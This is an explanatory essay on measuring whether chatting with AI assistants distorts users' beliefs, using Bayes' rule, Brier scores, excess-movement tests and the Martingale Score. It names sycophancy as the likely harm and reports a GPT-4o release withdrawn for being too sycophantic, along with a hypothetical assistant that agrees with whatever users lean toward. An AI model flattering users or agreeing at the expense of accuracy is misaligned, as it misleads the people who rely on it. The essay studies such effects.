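# Do conversations with AI assistants make people's beliefs less rational? How to measure it and what has been found

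## Beliefs as probabilities, and three ways they can go wrong

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in conversation. People use assistants to look things up and think things over, and their beliefs change as they read the replies. For example, a hypothetical user, Nadia, wonders whether Lake Baikal in Siberia holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined. Before asking the assistant, she thinks there is a 40% chance that it does. The assistant says it does, and she raises her estimate to 73%. When she asks whether it is sure, it repeats the answer, and she goes up to 85%. She then asks for the volumes, reads them, and goes up to 95%.

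Those four numbers are her belief trajectory, the series of probabilities that one person reports for one statement over time. Asking whether conversations with AI make people's beliefs less rational largely means asking whether each change in a trajectory was the right size for what the person had just learned.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out its two core rules. The first is that a person's degrees of belief should fit together as probabilities do, so someone who is 40% sure of a statement should be 60% sure that it is false. One argument for this rule is that a person who breaks it can be willing to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who is 75% sure of a statement and also 30% sure of its opposite should be willing to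 pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She would spend $105 on the two tickets and get back $100 whether or not the statement is true, losing $5 either way.

The second rule covers change. When evidence arrives, a person should discard the possibilities that it rules out and scale up the rest, keeping their proportions. Suppose Nadia knows that on questions like hers the assistant is right 80% of the time, whether the correct answer is "true" or "false". Picture 100 situations like the one she is in. In 40 of them the statement is true, and the assistant says so in 32. In the other 60 it is false, and the assistant wrongly says "true" in 12. Having read "true", she can discard the 56 situations in which the reply would have been "false". That leaves 44, and in 32 of those the statement is true:

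(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

This is Bayes' rule, and revising a probability this way, in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the new evidence, is called Bayesian updating. The arithmetic is quicker with odds. Nadia starts at 2 to 3. A reply of "true" is four times as likely if the statement is true (80% against 20%), so she multiplies her odds by four and gets 8 to 3, which is 73% again. Bayes' rule also implies that a Bayesian's belief after the next reply must on average equal her belief now. This is called the martingale property, and *Martingale Score* (2025) builds a test on it.

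The odds form shows why Nadia's second step was questionable. If the assistant would have repeated its answer just as readily had it been wrong, the repetition is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so she should multiply her odds by one and stay at 73%. Counting the repetition as an independent report would have taken her to 91%. Her 85% is too high unless the assistant tends to back down when it has made a mistake. The third step is different because the volumes are new evidence and might well justify 95%.

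Bayes' rule does not determine what probability a person should start with. Someone who started at 70% and read the same first reply as Nadia would move to 90%, and both would have followed the rule. Bayesians disagree about what makes a starting probability, or "prior", rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free of bias. This disagreement is one practical reason to judge people by how their beliefs change. Another is that judging Nadia's initial 40% fairly would require knowing everything she had ever heard about lakes.

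### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. If Nadia says a statement is 80% likely to be true and it turns out false, she may just have been unlucky. Luck averages out over many statements, so we can check whether about 80% of the statements she calls 80% likely turn out true. This agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, pointed out that people could check their own calibration by keeping a tally, but that they don't naturally group their predictions by how sure they were, so they rarely find out how well calibrated they are.

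The Brier score combines the same information into one number. It is the average, over all the statements, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If Nadia gives 80% to each of ten statements and eight are true, her gap is 0.2 on eight statements and 0.8 on the other two, and her score is 0.16. She would have scored 0.20 if she had said 100% for every statement, and 0.25 if she had said 50%.

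Brier designed the score to penalise false certainty. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he warned weather forecasters that one who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself". His example also shows why calibration alone is a weak standard. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale in Nadia's example, the scores are 0.21 and about 0.10.) A good Brier score therefore requires both well-calibrated probabilities and some ability to tell true statements from false ones.

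### Overconfidence, volatility and anchoring

Overconfidence is being surer of one's beliefs than their accuracy justifies. If Nadia's trajectory is 40, 73, 88, 96, and the assistant answered once and then repeated itself twice in different words, she may be overconfident. To confirm this, we need to check how many of the statements she ends up 96% sure of are true. If only three-quarters are, she is overconfident. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that psychologists used the word for three things: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They call the third "overprecision", and it is the closest to the sense used here. A user could become more modest about her own abilities and still grow too sure of what the assistant told her.

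Volatility is changing one's belief more than the information gained warrants. Nadia's belief would be volatile if it went from 40 to 75, 35, 80 and then 45 over four replies that each raised a minor consideration for or against. She would have learned little and ended up almost where she began, but crossed the middle of the scale four times. The same numbers could have been reasonable if the replies had reported a decisive measurement and then a decisive retraction.

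Anchoring is staying too close to a starting point, and a conversation with an AI has two. One is the user's own first view. Nadia might report 40%, 45%, 47% even though the assistant told her "true" and then showed her the volumes. The other is the AI's first answer. Suppose the assistant says "true", then withdraws this, explaining that it confused volume with depth and does not know. Her only evidence is gone, so she should return to about 40%. If she instead reports 40%, 73%, 70%, 68%, she is anchored on the withdrawn answer. The two kinds need separate names because the first makes a user move too little toward the AI's answer, while the second keeps her too close to it after its support is gone.

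Tversky and Kahneman, who named anchoring, tested both anchors that came from outside and anchors that people produced themselves. In one test, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. In another test, the anchor came from people's own unfinished arithmetic. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320.

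In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found something like anchoring on the AI's first answer in a shopping experiment. They showed 278 people product pages with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in random order. The summary changed opinions more when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated products on five-point scales and gave no probabilities, so the experiment shows that order matters but not which group's opinions were more reasonable.

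Both pulls appear together in work by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The experts' final figures leaned on both numbers almost equally, and slightly more on their own. Rosbach and colleagues read the pull of the AI's number as a moderate anchoring effect. That reading is open to question, since a person who averages two equally good and independent estimates ought to give them equal weight. A pull towards a number becomes anchoring in the sense of a failure only when it exceeds what the number is worth as evidence, and for this one has to know how reliable the source is. (Weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first answer to the advice that one moves, has the same limitation.)

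### A less accurate belief and a less rational one

Baikal does hold slightly more water than the Great Lakes. So when Nadia went from 73% to 85% because the assistant repeated itself, her belief became more accurate, even though the repetition gave her no good reason to change it.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, while rationality here means handling one's evidence as one should. Most philosophers treat the two as separate. Cohen and Comesaña's *Rationality and Truth* defends this traditional view against Timothy Williamson, who holds that only knowledge is rational and therefore that no false belief is. Much of the traditional view's appeal comes from a thought experiment described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*. A demon systematically deceives someone who has the same experiences as an ordinary person. Almost everything she believes about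 the world around her is false, but many people feel that she is no less justified than the ordinary person. In a milder, everyday case, an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly will move towards a falsehood the other 20% of the time.

People can also become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Suppose that on some set of questions Nadia alone picks the right answer 60% of the time and says she is 60% sure. Her Brier score is 0.24. Now she stops thinking and copies the assistant, which is right 80% of the time, and says she is 100% sure of every answer. Her score improves to 0.20, but she is now badly overconfident. A study that measured only accuracy would record the improvement but miss the overconfidence. Copying can be reasonable, though. If she knew the assistant's record, took its answers and said she was 80% sure, she would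 score 0.16 without being overconfident.

The experts in the tumour study were more accurate overall with the AI's help, but Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI estimates overturned initially correct judgments at a rate of about 7%. Neither result shows whether the experts reasoned worse. Some of the reversals may have been sensible deference to a tool that is usually right.

A consistent set of probabilities doesn't prove that someone is rational, either. Tversky and Kahneman describe a person who thinks tails becomes more likely after every run of heads. His probabilities for coin tosses can be consistent with one another and still contradict his belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. A test that looks only at trajectories can catch some failures, but a person can pass it and still be irrational.

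### Less rational than what?

People depart from Bayes' rule even without AI. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, participants answered questions such as the length of the Nile by giving ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Less than half of the ranges contained it.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) measured the errors in updating directly. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. The participants saw one card and gave the probability of each deck. When the decks were nearly alike, so a card carried very little information, people updated as if the card were more than twice as strong as it was. When the decks were very different, they treated it as about two-thirds as strong as it was. People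 switched from overreacting to underreacting where a card pointed to the right deck about 64% of the time. If people treated an assistant's answers as they treated the cards, they would underreact slightly to an assistant that is right 80% of the time, since that is above the switching point. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, showed the same pattern when they judged how much a basket changed a team's chances of winning, overreacting in the first quarter and underreacting in the fourth.

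The pattern is not universal. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people adjust too little for the features of a problem they neglect, and that neglecting several at once can make them overreact to both weak and strong evidence. Researchers therefore have no standard amount of human error to subtract.

A finding that people are overconfident after talking to an AI doesn't show that the AI made their beliefs less rational. If 75% of the statements they call 90% likely are true, they are overconfident, but if the figure would have been 65% without the AI, the conversation helped. The claim that AI makes beliefs less rational is causal, and it compares what people believe after using AI with what the same people would have believed without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually use a control group, randomly assigned to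 answer the same questions without the AI. Comparing users with non-users outside an experiment is less reliable, since people may turn to an assistant on the questions they feel least able to answer. Comparing the same people before and after a chat is also less reliable, because reconsidering a question can change someone's answer even without AI.

The main reason to expect harm is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. If the assistant is more likely to call a claim true when the user already leans toward believing it, its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, and a user who doesn't account for this will move further toward the view she already favored.

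Theorists have worked out when that drift would affect even a user who reasons perfectly, but their conclusions depend on their models' assumptions. Experimenters can include the no-AI control and ask participants for probabilities directly, but their studies usually last minutes or weeks and use questions the researchers chose. Records of real conversations cover the questions people bring to AI assistants, but they seldom contain stated probabilities and have no control group.

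## Tests of rationality that need only a record of someone's beliefs

Suppose a researcher has only the four probabilities from Nadia's chat: 40, 73, 85 and 95%. He doesn't know what the assistant told her, how reliable it is, or the correct answer to the question about Lake Baikal, so he can't tell whether she changed her belief by the right amount at any single step. But with the same kind of record from many chats, he can look for patterns that Bayes' rule excludes on average. This approach is useful for studying AI assistants because nobody has to judge how strong the evidence in each reply was. It also doesn't require a known correct answer, which much of what people discuss with an assistant, such as whether to change jobs, doesn't have.

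### Why the next change should be unpredictable

All these tests rest on the martingale property, the rule that a rational person's expected future belief equals her present one. It follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. Go back to the moment before Nadia's first reply, when she is at 40% and knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time. In 44 of 100 such situations the assistant says "true", which takes her to 32/44, or 73%, as before. It says "false" in the other 56, and the statement is true in 8 of those, so "false" would take her to 8/56, or 14%. To get her average belief after the reply, weight each result by how often it happens:

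(44/100) × (32/44) + (56/100) × (8/56) = 32/100 + 8/100 = 40%

The 44s and the 56s cancel, leaving the number of situations in which the statement is true, grouped by what the assistant says. Grouping them doesn't change the total. The same cancellation happens with any number of possible replies and any degree of reliability.

Nadia is certain to move from 40%, either up by 33 points (with a 44% chance) or down by 26 (with a 56% chance). Weighted by their chances, the two moves balance. She cannot rationally expect to go up on average, because if she had reason to expect that, she should already be more convinced.

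The rule applies at every later reply, whatever has happened so far. So nothing a person knows now, including her current belief and the direction of its last change, should predict which way her belief will change next. Each possible predictor gives a different test.

### Ulysses and the reflection principle

The reflection principle in philosophy is closely related to this rule. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) states it as a requirement that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold later. The requirement is stricter for someone with exact probabilities. Her probability for a statement, given that she will be 70% sure of it tomorrow, should be 70% now. Averaging over all the beliefs she might hold tomorrow gives the martingale property.

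Van Fraassen's main example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight for the morning. Suppose his own manual implies that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in during the night. Even someone who knows no meteorology can see that something is wrong with the evening forecast. Another argument for the principle uses bets. Someone who sells a bet for $40 today, knowing that she will value it at $60 tomorrow, will be willing to buy it back tomorrow at a loss of $20. Van Fraassen had used such arguments earlier, but by 1995 he no longer wanted to rest the principle on them.

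Van Fraassen also didn't want to rest the reflection principle on Bayes' rule. Anyone who follows the rule satisfies the principle, but he thinks a rational person may change her mind in other ways, and he proposes reflection as a weaker condition that she should still meet. If he is right, people who fail a martingale test can't defend themselves by saying they never accepted Bayes' rule.

A known problem is that people should not always move their present opinions towards the ones they expect to hold later. Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but expects to believe the opposite once he hears the sirens. He would be foolish to move towards that later belief now. Similarly, a dinner guest who can predict how confident he will be of his driving after drinking heavily should not adopt that confidence beforehand. Forgetting raises a milder version of the problem,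 since a person who is sure today that she had a croissant for breakfast may find it unlikely a year from now.

Van Fraassen defends the principle against all of these. He argues that a bewitched or drunken man is no longer forming opinions in the relevant sense, and that a person who is still in control and has had warning should commit herself to changing her mind only for good reasons. In the croissant case, he holds that a year later she should have no definite opinion about that particular day. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle so that it covers only changes of mind that the person herself regards as reasonable. Spohn (2023) treats it as well known that the principle holds only under restrictions. Either view leads to much the same practical advice, which is not to defer to a future belief that you expect to form badly.

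Maher's view in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) suits conversations with AI better. He denies that reflection is a requirement of rationality, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to go through with a change that violates it. Suppose a user has noticed that an evening with a flattering assistant always leaves her surer of her business plan. She isn't wrong to expect this, and she shouldn't become surer today to match. If she makes a mistake, it is becoming surer that evening. A record of beliefs contains the changes people went through with, whether or not they foresaw them, so the tests assess those changes.

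### Movement and uncertainty reduction

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin turn the martingale property into a test. The idea is that people who keep changing their minds ought to be learning something. Movement measures how much someone changed her mind, and is the sum of the squared changes in her belief. Uncertainty reduction measures how much she learned. The uncertainty of a belief p is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and uncertainty reduction is how much this falls from her first belief to her last. They show that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence she sees and however fast it arrives.

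The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from belief a to belief b, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

The first factor on the right is fixed before the step happens. The second is the change in belief with its sign reversed, which averages zero from any starting point by the martingale property. So the product averages zero, and so does the excess movement, which is the sum of these products over any number of steps.

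Their example uses two fair coins, tossed one after the other. A person starts with a 25% belief that both will land heads. If the first lands tails, her belief drops to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, her belief rises to 50%, and the second coin then takes it to 0% or 100%. Either way, her total movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The first coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so her expected movement is 3/16. This equals the fall in her uncertainty, from 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 at the start to zero at the end. Any rational person who starts at 25% and eventually learns the truth must have the same expected movement, whether she learns it all at once or through small hints over a year.

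The changes must be squared because the sum of their absolute sizes could be arbitrarily large for a Bayesian who received many small pieces of evidence. The answers must also be probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of estimates of a quantity, however erratic, can be very likely for some Bayesian, because we can't tell whether a change is large without knowing how far the quantity might range. The test therefore can't be applied to ratings on a five-point scale, like those in the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues.

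### What one chat can show

In one invented chat, the user reports beliefs of 60, 85, 70 and 72%. Her movement is 0.085, more than twice her uncertainty reduction of 0.038. In another, the user's reported beliefs rise steadily from 60 to 70, 80 and 90%. His movement is only 0.03, while his uncertainty reduction is 0.15.

These two records are not enough to call the first user volatile or the second entrenched. Suppose the second user had asked the assistant to run three checks on a claim, any one of which could have refuted it outright. Each time the claim passed, he rightly became a little more confident. At 60%, he expected a 6 in 7 chance of rising to 70% and a 1 in 7 chance of falling to zero, which average out to 60%. The chance of the claim passing all three checks and his confidence reaching 90% was 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9, or two in three. A perfect Bayesian in his position would therefore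 have produced this smooth climb in two-thirds of cases. In the remaining third, his confidence would have fallen to zero with a great deal of movement, and the average excess over all the cases is exactly zero.

This is why Augenblick and Rabin find that no single trajectory can be strong evidence of too little movement. A single trajectory can be strong evidence of too much movement, but the threshold is high. For a belief that starts at 50%, their simplest argument shows that a Bayesian's movement will exceed 5 at most 5% of the time. They prove that the true 5% cutoff is below 2.07 and suspect, from numerical work, that it is around 1.3. Reaching 1.3 would take about eight swings between 70% and 30%, and the first user's movement was only 0.085.

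Researchers therefore pool chats and test whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when the movements in the whole data set add up to at least 3, which would take about 35 chats like the first. (That makes the usual statistics trustworthy. It doesn't guarantee enough data to find a small bias.)

The researcher can use the pooled test without asking for a probability after every reply, because a Bayesian's beliefs satisfy the equality even when they are sampled only occasionally. The test also allows for users who overlook some of what the assistant wrote, since their beliefs can still move like those of a Bayesian who saw less. As a result, it can't detect a user who is completely anchored on her first view. If she reports 40%, is shown the volumes of the lakes, and still reports 40%, her movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero, so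 she satisfies the equality exactly.

The test also cannot detect bias in changes that start at 50%, where the factor (2a − 1) is zero. If an assistant moved every undecided user from 50% to 75% on some political claim, the change would be entirely predictable but would produce no excess movement. Checking whether the average change is zero would catch this. Detecting a user who overreacts to the assistant's first answer and corrects herself one message later requires a different test, of whether each change predicts the next. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test is not the best for every kind of irrationality. They chose it because it is good at finding the biases that psychologists most often report.

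### Forecasters without chatbots

The largest set of individual belief trajectories that Augenblick and Rabin examined comes from a forecasting study that ran from 2011 to 2014, well before today's AI assistants. Its organisers recruited volunteers through scientific and professional societies, research centres and alumni groups, and encouraged them to keep updating their probabilities for geopolitical events. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 events, adding the actual outcome to the end of each trajectory. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than they should have, given how much their uncertainty fell.

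Excess movement was positive for 64% of forecasters, and it seems to be partly a personal trait. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 across all forecasters but 0.71 among those who made an above-average number of forecasts. The study paid participants for taking part but not for being accurate, so people with money at stake might do better. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came much closer to the equality during sports matches. Movement there exceeded uncertainty reduction by 4.6%, and by 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. But a price combines many people's opinions, so it needn't behave like any one person's belief.

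Given these results, finding 20% excess movement among people chatting with an AI assistant would not by itself be evidence that the assistant had affected them.

An average near zero can also hide overreaction and underreaction that cancel out. In a card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They also ran the movement test on sports betting and on options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much far from the end of a match or the expiry of an option, when a day's news is weak evidence about the result, and too little near the end. Researchers who pool long chats may want to separate the early replies from the late ones.

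### The traces of four biases

More than one kind of mistake could make beliefs move too much. Augenblick and Rabin compare four, using the odds form of Bayes' rule. Base-rate neglect gives the prior too little weight, and confirmation bias, as they model it, gives it too much. Overreaction gives the new evidence too much weight, and underreaction gives it too little. They model each mistake by raising either the prior odds or the strength of the evidence to a power above or below one before multiplying the two.

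In the first three columns of the table, a user gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and consults an assistant that is right 80% of the time. The columns show what she would then believe under each bias if it squared the relevant odds or took their square root. The last three columns show what Augenblick and Rabin prove about someone who starts at 50% and sees a long series of independent signals.

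| | After "false" | After "true" | Average next belief | Movement against a Bayesian's | Certainty against a Bayesian's | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 6% | 50% | 20% | same | same | zero |
| Base-rate neglect | 11% | 67% | 29% | more | less | positive |
| Confirmation bias | 2% | 20% | 7% | less | more | negative |
| Overreaction | 2% | 80% | 27% | more | more | positive |
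| Underreaction | 11% | 33% | 18% | less | less | negative |

The signs follow from the column of averages. Base-rate neglect and overreaction both pull the average belief from 20% back towards 50%, while the other two biases push it further away. For base-rate neglect and confirmation bias, the long-run results on excess movement hold only if the bias is strong. The sign of the excess narrows the possible biases from four to two. Telling those two apart requires knowing what a Bayesian would have believed on the same evidence, which a record of beliefs doesn't contain.

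The classic demonstration of base-rate neglect, the oddest of the four, is an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, which *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) recounts. People read a description of a man and judged how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds of "engineer" should have been about 5.4 times higher with 70 engineers than with 30. Over five descriptions, the average answers were 55% and 50%, which makes the odds only 1.2 times higher.

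Benjamin and colleagues work out what happens when someone treats each new belief as her next prior and gives that prior too little weight. Old evidence fades and the latest message counts most, so her beliefs never settle, although on average they are too moderate. She can even become less confident after hearing evidence that supports her belief. Suppose a user is 90% sure of something, which is odds of 9 to 1, and underweights this prior by taking the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1. A mildly supportive reply that multiplies the odds by 1.5 then raises them only to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

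The amount of excess movement is a poor guide to how severe the bias is. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, neglecting the prior very slightly, by raising the prior odds to the power 0.95, produced 14% too much movement, and a power of 0.75 produced 144% too much. Confirmation bias had smaller effects, which didn't grow steadily with the bias. Powers of 1.05, 1.15 and 1.25 produced 8%, 13% and 10% too little movement. If the records continue until the truth is known, strong confirmation bias can even produce too much movement, because people who have become sure of a falsehood then have to reverse their belief completely.

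The rows for confirmation bias and overreaction both describe people who end up too certain, but confirmation bias produces too little movement and overreaction too much. In the earlier example where the assistant answers once and then repeats itself, Nadia's beliefs of 40, 73, 88 and 96% have a movement of 0.14 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.20. She may well be overconfident, even though she shows no excess movement. Someone who overreacted to a mixed set of replies could be just as overconfident and have moved far too much. Excess movement alone therefore can't show that people have become overconfident, because that depends on how often they turn out to be right.

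Comparing beliefs with outcomes is not enough either. Suppose Nadia starts at 50% on a claim and repeatedly asks an assistant that gives a fresh, independent verdict each time and is right 80% of the time. She remembers only the latest verdict, so she says 80% after each "true" and 20% after each "false". She is perfectly calibrated, since the statements she calls 80% likely are true 80% of the time. But as she keeps asking, the total movement in her beliefs grows without limit, while her uncertainty stays the same after the first verdict. Augenblick and Rabin use this extreme case of base-rate neglect to show that tests of calibration and excess movement detect different errors.

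### The Martingale Score

*Martingale Score* takes a more direct route from the same property. If nothing should predict the next change, then the starting belief shouldn't predict it, and one can test this with a regression. The researcher plots each change in belief against the belief before the change, fits a straight line, and takes its slope:

change = intercept + slope × starting belief + error

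The slope is the Martingale Score. A Bayesian's average change is zero at every starting belief, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which is entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, the average change for people who start at 80% is 6 points higher than for people who start at 20%. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

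The score was designed for language models, not for the people who use them. The study tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier and since overtaken. They forecast events listed on the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, predicted whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper given its abstract and reviews, and judged contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, with instructions to be critical of its own opinion, or with instructions to argue only for it.

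Another model, usually GPT-4o, then read the reasoning and gave the statement a probability after each step. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people who rated small samples. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so each trajectory shows how this model's probability changed as it followed the argument. The reasoning model might have given different probabilities if asked.

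In step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. It averaged 0.04 per step for forecasts, 0.09 for the conference papers and 0.10 for the contested opinions. Even a small drift per step can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Asking a model to be critical of itself hardly reduced the slope, which averaged 0.072 across all setups with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Debate did better, at least on forecasts, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed reliably from zero.

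Forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so the study could compare the score with accuracy. Setups with slopes further from zero had worse (higher) Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasting, the fitted line gives a Brier score just below 0.25 at a slope of zero and above 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. Someone who always says 50% would score 0.25. The relation remained after adjusting for the model, the instructions, the question type and the style of reasoning. *Martingale Score* goes too far in describing this as showing that entrenchment causes inaccuracy. Nobody changed a model's entrenchment while holding the rest of its reasoning fixed, so bad reasoning may cause both. The study found no such link for the conference papers, which it attributes to noise in acceptance decisions.

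*Martingale Score* leaves it to future work to apply the score to people who talk to an assistant. A result from the same paper suggests that the models' scores can't stand in for the users', because a model can flatter its users without being unusually entrenched when it reasons by itself. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being too sycophantic. The researchers tested it before the withdrawal, and in step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions it had slopes of 0.016 on forecasts and 0.070 on contested opinions. A version from a week later had slopes of 0.002 and 0.067. The sycophantic version doesn't stand out, though the comparison is loose because the two tests used different prompts.

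The extension can also mislead when many users discuss the same question. Suppose a hundred users start with beliefs between 20 and 80% on a question about Lake Baikal, and the assistant shows all of them the volumes. They all reasonably end at 95%. Those who started lowest rose the most, so the slope is −1, the opposite of entrenchment. A more stubborn group discussing the same question might give a slope of zero. The martingale property holds on average across statements that turn out true and statements that turn out false, and a single question provides only one kind. The score therefore needs many different questions, with true and false statements in about the proportions that the users' starting beliefs imply.

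For trajectories with just two reports, one before the chat and one after, excess movement and the Martingale Score are nearly the same measurement. Excess movement is then (2a − 1)(a − b), or −2 × (a − 1/2) × (b − a). If the average starting belief is 1/2, the average of (a − 1/2) × (b − a) is the covariance of the starting belief and the change, and the slope of the regression is that covariance divided by the variance of the starting belief. Hence

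expected excess movement = −2 × slope × variance of the starting belief

With a slope of 0.1 and starting beliefs that have a standard deviation of 30 points (a variance of 0.09), the expected excess is −0.018. Entrenchment and too little movement are the same finding here, so a study that reports both has only one piece of evidence. If the average starting belief isn't 1/2, any general drift up or down also affects the excess, and a study can find one without the other.

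### Good updating from a bad start

Under the martingale property, a person expects her future changes in belief to average zero. Whether they do in the researcher's data also depends on whether her expectations were accurate. All the tests in this section therefore assess a person's updating and her starting view together.

Suppose users are 80% sure of each of a hundred claims, of which only 60 are true, and an assistant settles every claim with decisive evidence. The users go to 100% on 60 claims and to 0% on 40. Their average movement is 0.28 and their uncertainty reduction is 0.16, so by this test they moved 75% too much. Yet they updated perfectly, and the assistant helped them. The excess comes from correcting their initial overconfidence. A no-AI control group wouldn't fix the problem, because people who learned nothing would stay at 80% and show no excess, which would make the assistant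 look harmful by comparison. Knowing which claims are true would reveal the mistake, since the users' Brier score falls from 0.28 to zero.

A user's starting beliefs include beliefs about how reliable the AI is. Suppose Nadia is 60% sure of a claim and, as before, assumes the assistant is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, "true" should move her to 86% and "false" to 27%, and she expects her belief after the answer to average 60%. But suppose the assistant actually says "true" nine times out of ten to anyone who leans that way, whatever the facts. Over many such claims, her belief will rise to 80% on average. Because this drift is predictable, the tests would detect entrenchment, even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly every time. Theorists have built simulated users whose beliefs go wrong in this way because they are mistaken about how the chatbot behaves.

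Whether she is irrational depends on whether she had reason to know better. If the assistant's habit was plain from earlier chats and she ignored it, she mishandled her evidence about it. If she had no way to find out, the fault seems to lie with the assistant. The drift matters in both cases if we want to know whether conversations with AI distort beliefs, but the remedies differ, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the trajectory of her beliefs alone.

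Modest errors in the starting view may have little effect on the tests. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the simulated people updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. Even with 100 trajectories, the movement test rejected them about 6% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. However, each trajectory ran to 100 signals, so the first few steps had little influence on the result. Those steps make up a much larger share of a chat with only three or four replies.

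### Noise in the reports

Someone who is 66% sure may type 60 or 70, and may type something else if asked again five minutes later. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error with variance σ² adds 2σ² of false excess movement at every step. An error in one report affects both the change before it and the change after it, which increases the average squared change. The average uncertainty reduction stays the same as long as the error variance stays constant.

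With a standard deviation of 10 points, this comes to 2 × 0.1², or 0.02 per step. Over three steps that is 0.06, more than the excess in the first invented chat, so users who only answered carelessly would look volatile. Rounding is a smaller problem. In the simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% had a small effect in varying directions, while rounding to the nearest 10% added about 9% to movement in the one case tested.

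Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise could account for the forecasters' 20% excess only if errors had a standard deviation of 13 points for beliefs near 50%, which they consider implausible. They add that if beliefs really do fluctuate at random by that much, the fluctuation is itself a departure from rationality and should not be subtracted. This reasoning is fair for people who volunteered to forecast and had time to think, but errors of 10 points or more are easier to believe for users interrupted in the middle of a chat.

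Noise in reported beliefs lowers the Martingale Score and can hide entrenchment. If a user's first report is too high by chance, her next will probably be lower, which looks in the regression like a real fall from a high starting belief. This lowers the slope by about the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the reported starting beliefs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and the reported starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. The language models' slopes averaged between 0.04 and 0.10. A group of users with a true slope of 0.10 would show a slope of about −0.02 in such data, and a researcher would conclude that they weren't entrenched.

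A randomly assigned no-AI control deals with much of this, provided that each person reports only twice. Only noise in the first report then distorts the two measures, and everyone gives that report before the groups are treated differently. Both slopes shift down by the same 0.11. The difference between them shrinks by about a ninth but keeps its sign. The control helps less if people also report during the chat. People who copy a figure from the assistant's reply will report more consistently than people left to think for themselves, and that alone would reduce their excess movement.

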